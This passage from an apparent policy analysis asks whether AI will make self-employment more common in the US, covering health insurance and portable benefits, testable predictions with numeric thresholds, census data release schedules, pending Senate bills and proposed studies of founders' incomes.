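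Suppose a programmer earns $100,000 and her employer spends $15,000 on her health insurance. To be as well off working for herself, she has to earn roughly $123,000 after expenses. If she has no work for two months of the year, she earns about $102,000 at the same rate and is about $20,000 worse off. An employee usually gets paid even when the firm has little work for her.

Health insurance seems to keep some people in jobs they would like to leave. Americans qualify for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, at 65. Robert Fairlie, Kanika Kapur and Susan Gates found in *Is Employer-Based Health Insurance a Barrier to Entrepreneurship?* (2011) that business ownership rises just after people turn 65 but not after other birthdays around that age. Washington Monthly (2025) argues that the fear of losing such benefits stops workers from leaving their employers.

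Self-employment has recently become more expensive. Many self-employed Americans buy health insurance on Affordable Care Act marketplaces with help from a tax credit, and Congress let a more generous version of that credit expire at the end of 2025. The Center for American Progress's *ACA Premium Spikes Will Derail Disabled People’s Careers* reports that this more than doubled what subsidized enrollees pay for coverage. Business applications still reached a record in 2026. That would make sense if many applicants were keeping their jobs and running a business on the side, or had no job with insurance to give up.

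French workers risk less by becoming self-employed because public health insurance covers residents whether or not they have an employer, and unemployed people who start a business can keep some of their benefits while it gets going. If the business later fails, they may qualify for about €800 a month for six months, though the conditions are strict. However, the French minimum wage doesn't protect the self-employed.

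In the early 2000s, France made it safer for unemployed people to start a business by protecting their right to benefits if it failed. Johan Hombert, Antoinette Schoar and colleagues found in *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?* (2020) that the change led many more people to start firms, and that these firms survived and grew about as well as earlier ones. The new firms also took some employment away from existing firms, so the net gain in jobs was smaller than the number of new firms suggests.

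### Portable benefits and who bears the risk

Palagashvili wants benefits to belong to workers and follow them between clients and jobs. A US company that pays into a contractor's health or retirement account risks having a court treat the payment as evidence that the contractor is really an employee. By July 2026, ten states had passed laws for voluntary benefit schemes under which such a contribution doesn't by itself decide the worker's status. Palagashvili would like Congress to adopt the same rule nationally, because workers who leave a job to work independently lose their employer's benefits.

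The case is strongest for someone like the consultant with ten clients. None of them is her employer in the ordinary sense, each could contribute a little, and losing one would cut her income by about a tenth. But the contributions may not buy much. A client that added 5% to fees of $60,000 would contribute $3,000 a year, about a third of the typical cost of employer health insurance for one person.

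Critics worry more about workers with a single client. The Roosevelt Institute argues that firms treat workers as independent contractors while keeping many of the functions of an employer. For example, an app may set a courier's pay and assign her deliveries. When orders fall, the company pays her less, but she still has to pay for her car. The same money in a benefits account would help her, but it wouldn't give her a minimum wage or unemployment insurance. If the account also made contracting look more respectable, companies might turn more jobs into contract work.

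The laws that Palagashvili supports don't settle whether the courier is an employee, since courts can still consider who controls her work. Abraham and colleagues can't identify individual cases of misclassification, but they consider their results consistent with other evidence that it is widespread. AI might make it even easier for a company to misclassify workers as contractors, because software can assign tasks to hundreds of them and check the results without any human supervisors.

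## What data would settle the question

Claims (a) to (c) lead to different predictions, and official statistics could contradict most of those predictions within about four years. A rise in self-employment alone won't show who was right.

### Predictions that could fail

Supporters of the claims rarely say what would prove them wrong, so we set the thresholds in the table ourselves, based on how much each series has changed in the past.

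| Claim | Series | Threshold | Known by |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) More people start businesses | Number of solo businesses | Growth of at least 5% in 2025 or 2026 | End of 2028 |
| (a), with AI as a cause | The same, by industry | At least 5 points more growth in AI-exposed sectors than in construction and wholesale trade, 2023 to 2026 | End of 2028 |
| (b) More people live mainly from a business | Self-employed share of workers, by main job | At least 11% in both 2029 and 2030 | January 2031 |
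| (b), with reasonable earnings | Solo businesses by annual receipts | At least a third of the businesses added between 2023 and 2026 take in $25,000 or more | End of 2028 |
| (c) Most people do | Self-employed share of workers | At least 15% in 2030 | January 2031 |

The test for claim (a) counts solo businesses rather than business applications because an application doesn't show that a business ever traded. According to the Census Bureau's *About the Nonemployer Statistics Program*, the annual count comes from income-tax records and includes only businesses with receipts of at least $1,000, or $1 in construction, which excludes most that never trade. The count was 30.4 million in 2023, up 2.1% from 2022, based on figures in Morris County EDC's *Census Bureau Data Tell the Small Business Story*. The Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly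 Every Year* (2025) reports that the fastest growth in nearly two decades was in 2021 (4.9%) and 2022 (4.7%), so 5% would be exceptional.

Annual growth of 5% in the number of solo businesses is still a fair threshold. About 35% of solo businesses in a typical year are new, so 10% more starts would add about 3.5 points to that year's growth, raising it from an ordinary 2% to more than 5%. Business applications from people unlikely to hire have risen by about a third since 2022. Palagashvili told the Hoover Institution that a forthcoming study by the Economic Innovation Group shows that these applications and the number of solo businesses have moved closely together in the past. If they still do, growth should easily exceed 5%. Growth of only 2% or 3% would suggest that most of the extra applications never led to $1,000 of sales, or that more of the existing businesses had closed.

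Comparing industries tests whether AI is involved. Palagashvili's two groups of sectors had similar trends in applications from 2015 until 2024, so a 5-point gap between them in actual business starts would be unusual. If starts have risen as much as applications, the gap should exceed 10 points by 2026. Remote work could produce the same gap, so it would support AI as a cause without proving it.

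A brief jump isn't enough to support claim (b). The 0.6-point rise in unincorporated self-employment during the pandemic had disappeared by the end of 2023. A rise from just under 10% to 11% of all workers would be about twice as large and would take roughly two million more owners. The 174,000 businesses a year in Gusto's estimate would supply less than half of those owners by 2030, even if none closed. The test could therefore miss a small but real effect, which would probably appear first in occupations such as consulting.

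A change in survey questions could also make self-employment appear to grow. If the household survey adopted questions that found all the self-employed people Abraham and colleagues think it misses, measured self-employment would jump from about 10% to 14% even if no one changed how they worked. The Census Bureau's survey of AI use has already had such a jump. In November 2025, the Bureau stopped asking about AI used "in the production of goods or services" and began asking about AI used in any business function. Reported use rose from 10% to 17%, according to Palagashvili. If the household survey changes, statisticians will need to keep asking some people the old questions for a while.

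The household survey also counts a business as someone's main job even if it earns almost nothing, so the table includes a test based on receipts. In 2019 about a third of solo businesses took in $25,000 or more before expenses. If most of the new ones are sidelines, fewer than a third of them will take in that much. Inflation makes this test a little easier to pass every year. Solo businesses took in nearly $1.8 trillion in 2023, or about $59,000 each, up from just under $50,000 in 2019, but consumer prices rose by about the same percentage.

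### What it would take by 2040

Claim (c) usually comes without a date. If the deadline is 2040, the number of extra owners needed is

extra owners a year = (target share × workers − current owners) ÷ years

The United States has about 162 million workers, of whom 15.7 million are self-employed. If the workforce does not grow, raising the self-employed share to 25% in 14 years would mean adding (0.25 × 162 − 15.7) ÷ 14, or about 1.8 million self-employed workers a year.

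In Pew's figures, the largest lasting rise in self-employment was from 10.2% of workers in 1976 to 12.2% in 1994. Total employment grew from roughly 89 million to 123 million over the same period, so the number of self-employed people rose from about 9 million to 15 million.

| | Extra self-employed people a year | Rise in share a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 to 1994 | 330,000 | 0.11 points |
| 25% by 2040 | 1.8 million | 1.1 points |
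| 50% by 2040 | 4.7 million | 2.9 points |

The rise in share is the fairer comparison, because more than half of the earlier increase in numbers came from a growing workforce. The self-employed share would have to rise about 10 times as fast as it did then to reach 25%, and 26 times as fast to reach 50%. Starting from Abraham and colleagues' broader count would lower the yearly numbers only to about 1.2 million for 25% and 4.1 million for 50%.

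These figures are also net of people who give up. If one owner in ten went back to a job each year, keeping half the workforce self-employed would take about 8 million new owners a year, which is more than the number of business applications Americans file annually.

Self-employment could rise slowly at first and speed up later. If the share grew by about 12% a year to reach 50% in 2040, it would be only about 15.5% in 2030, which is why the threshold is 15%. Supporters could still argue that the rapid growth will come after 2030, but a share of 10% that year would have to rise by an average of 4 percentage points a year to reach 50% in 2040.

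### When the figures come out

The Census Bureau published its count of solo businesses for 2024 on 29 September 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases 2024 Nonemployer Statistics* (2026), three months after the date in its *Upcoming Releases* (2026). The 2024 figures are mainly a baseline, because business applications began their latest climb only late that year. The 2022 figures came out in December 2024 and the 2023 figures in May 2025, so recent releases have come 16 to 24 months after the end of the year they covered. The dates below for later years are estimates based on that delay.

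| Data | Release |
|---|---|
| Household survey, individual records for November 2026 | 10 December 2026, then monthly |
| Solo businesses in 2025 | May to December 2027 (estimate) |
| Solo businesses in 2026 | May to December 2028 (estimate) |
| Five-year survival of employer firms founded in 2023 | September 2030 (estimate) |

The Census Bureau's Business Dynamics Statistics track the survival of firms with employees, so they won't show how long solo businesses last. The 2023 edition came out in September 2025, and CORI (2026), a group that works on rural economies, expected the 2024 edition in September 2026. On that schedule, one-year survival for firms founded in 2025 should be available in about September 2028. It would be an early warning if far more than the usual fifth of those firms closed in their first year.

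A recent federal order could make some of these figures less useful. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), which took effect on 4 June, bans noise infusion, a method of altering figures slightly so that nobody can work out what a particular business earns. The Census Bureau has used it in the solo-business statistics since 2005 and is now looking for a replacement. Before 2005 it withheld figures that might identify someone. If it does so again, national totals should be fine, but some figures for narrow industries, which are the most useful for measuring AI's effect, may disappear. 404 Media reports that the Bureau's former chief scientist, John Abowd, also listed the business formation statistics, which include the monthly applications, among the affected products.

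### What Congress might add

The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill, would require new or better questions about AI in five federal surveys within a year of becoming law. The surveys include the household survey, the Census Bureau's survey of AI use and a survey of how Americans spend their time. The questions would cover which kinds of AI people use, how often, for which tasks and with what results. The bill provides no extra money for these changes.

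It would also create:

- a trial series on how workers move between jobs in at least 15 occupations, with the first figures due within 18 months;
- a programme through which AI companies could voluntarily share anonymised data on who uses their products;
- a rule that employers must say in mass-layoff notices if AI was a substantial factor, and estimate its share of the job losses.

The household survey would be the most useful of these for claim (b), because it could show whether people who use AI are more likely to work for themselves. The new series on job moves could miss people who start a business, because the bill models it on an existing Census tool that relies on employers' wage records, though the bill allows other sources.

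LegiScan's *Bill Texts* shows that Senator Jim Banks's bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee on 3 December 2025. A subcommittee discussed it on 29 July 2026, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), but it seems not to have advanced since. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. A second bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI DATA Act* (2026), would pay for surveys that follow the same people for many years. It would also require quarterly figures on AI and hiring, but from a survey that covers only employers.

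Some improvements don't need a new law. A letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office urges the statistical agencies to add AI questions to existing surveys. Palagashvili proposes a monthly series of applications likely to become solo businesses. The Census Bureau could build it by linking applications to its records of solo businesses, as it already does with employers. The series would give an estimate for claim (a) almost two years before the annual count.

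### Following founders' incomes

Researchers could use tax records to find out whether new owners are better off, which even perfect counts wouldn't show. They would take everyone who first reported business income after 2022 and add up each person's wages and profits for the three years before that first report and at least three years after it. They would then compare each founder with employees of the same age, occupation and earlier pay who stayed in their jobs. Founders whose businesses closed would have to remain in the study, because leaving them out would overstate how well founders do.

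If the typical founder in an exposed occupation had steady wages beforehand and was earning more than similar employees by the third year, that would be strong evidence for claim (b), and that opportunity drew people into business more than a lack of work pushed them. If most founders had lost their wages first and still earned less three years later, the new businesses would look more like a response to a weak job market.

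Annual records can hide the order of events. If a programmer's wages stopped in May and her first client paid her in July, she may have resigned or been laid off. Unemployment benefits would help tell these cases apart, because they are taxable and people who resign usually can't claim them. Underreported profits would make founders look poorer than they are. Tax returns also don't show who uses AI, so researchers would have to compare occupations or add a survey.

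*Business Owners and the Self-Employed* comes closest to this design. It covers the owners of tens of millions of solo businesses and measures their moves into and out of wage jobs. No one seems to have announced a version for people who started businesses after ChatGPT's release.

### A trial with would-be founders

A randomised trial could test premise 3 directly. Researchers would recruit employees who want to start a business, give half of them advanced AI agents and training, and track both groups' total income for at least two years.

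A trial would need to be large. Suppose 10% of the comparison group makes a living from a business after two years, and AI raises that to 13%. Researchers would need about 1,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Kenyan trial had 640 people in total, all of whom already owned businesses.

Claim (b) would gain support if more people in the AI group made a living from a business and their average income was at least as high as the comparison group's. If more of them started businesses but no more made a living from one, the result would support only claim (a). The comparison group can also buy AI, so the trial would measure the value of better tools and training, not of having AI at all. A more serious problem is that 1,800 founders scattered across a country would barely affect prices, while millions would have a larger effect. To measure that effect,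 researchers could offer the tools to most would-be founders in some towns and none in others, and track existing businesses too.

No such trial seems to be under way. Palagashvili cites a related experiment, *Mapping AI into Production* by Hyunjin Kim and colleagues (2026), in which AI helped start-ups complete more tasks, win more customers and earn more revenue without reducing their demand for workers. Those companies already existed, so the experiment can't show whether AI turns employees into owners.

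### What clients do after they adopt AI

AI could lead companies to replace employees with freelancers, or to replace freelancers with software. Researchers could find out which by identifying when each company first paid for AI, then comparing its later spending on freelancers and on payroll with spending at similar companies that hadn't yet adopted AI.

If spending moved from payroll to freelancers, AI would be shifting work from firms to the market, as Coase's theory allows, and claim (b) would look more likely. If spending on freelancers fell while payroll held steady, clients would be bringing the work back in-house. A fall in freelance job advertisements could mean either that or a general fall in demand for the work.

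Researchers would also need to count how many freelancers companies pay, not just how much they spend on them. If a company used to pay ten copywriters $5,000 each and now pays one AI consultant $60,000, it spends $10,000 more on freelancers but supports fewer of them. Companies may also adopt AI because they are already cutting costs, so a later drop in freelance spending may not be due to AI. Their staff may have used personal ChatGPT accounts long before the company first paid for AI.

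A bank could run this study, since JPMorganChase's research already identifies when small businesses start paying for AI. The tax authority could cover more companies by using the forms on which they report payments to contractors. Palagashvili wants Congress to have the Census Bureau link its AI survey to hiring and pay records. Adding the contractor payment forms would extend the comparison to freelancers.
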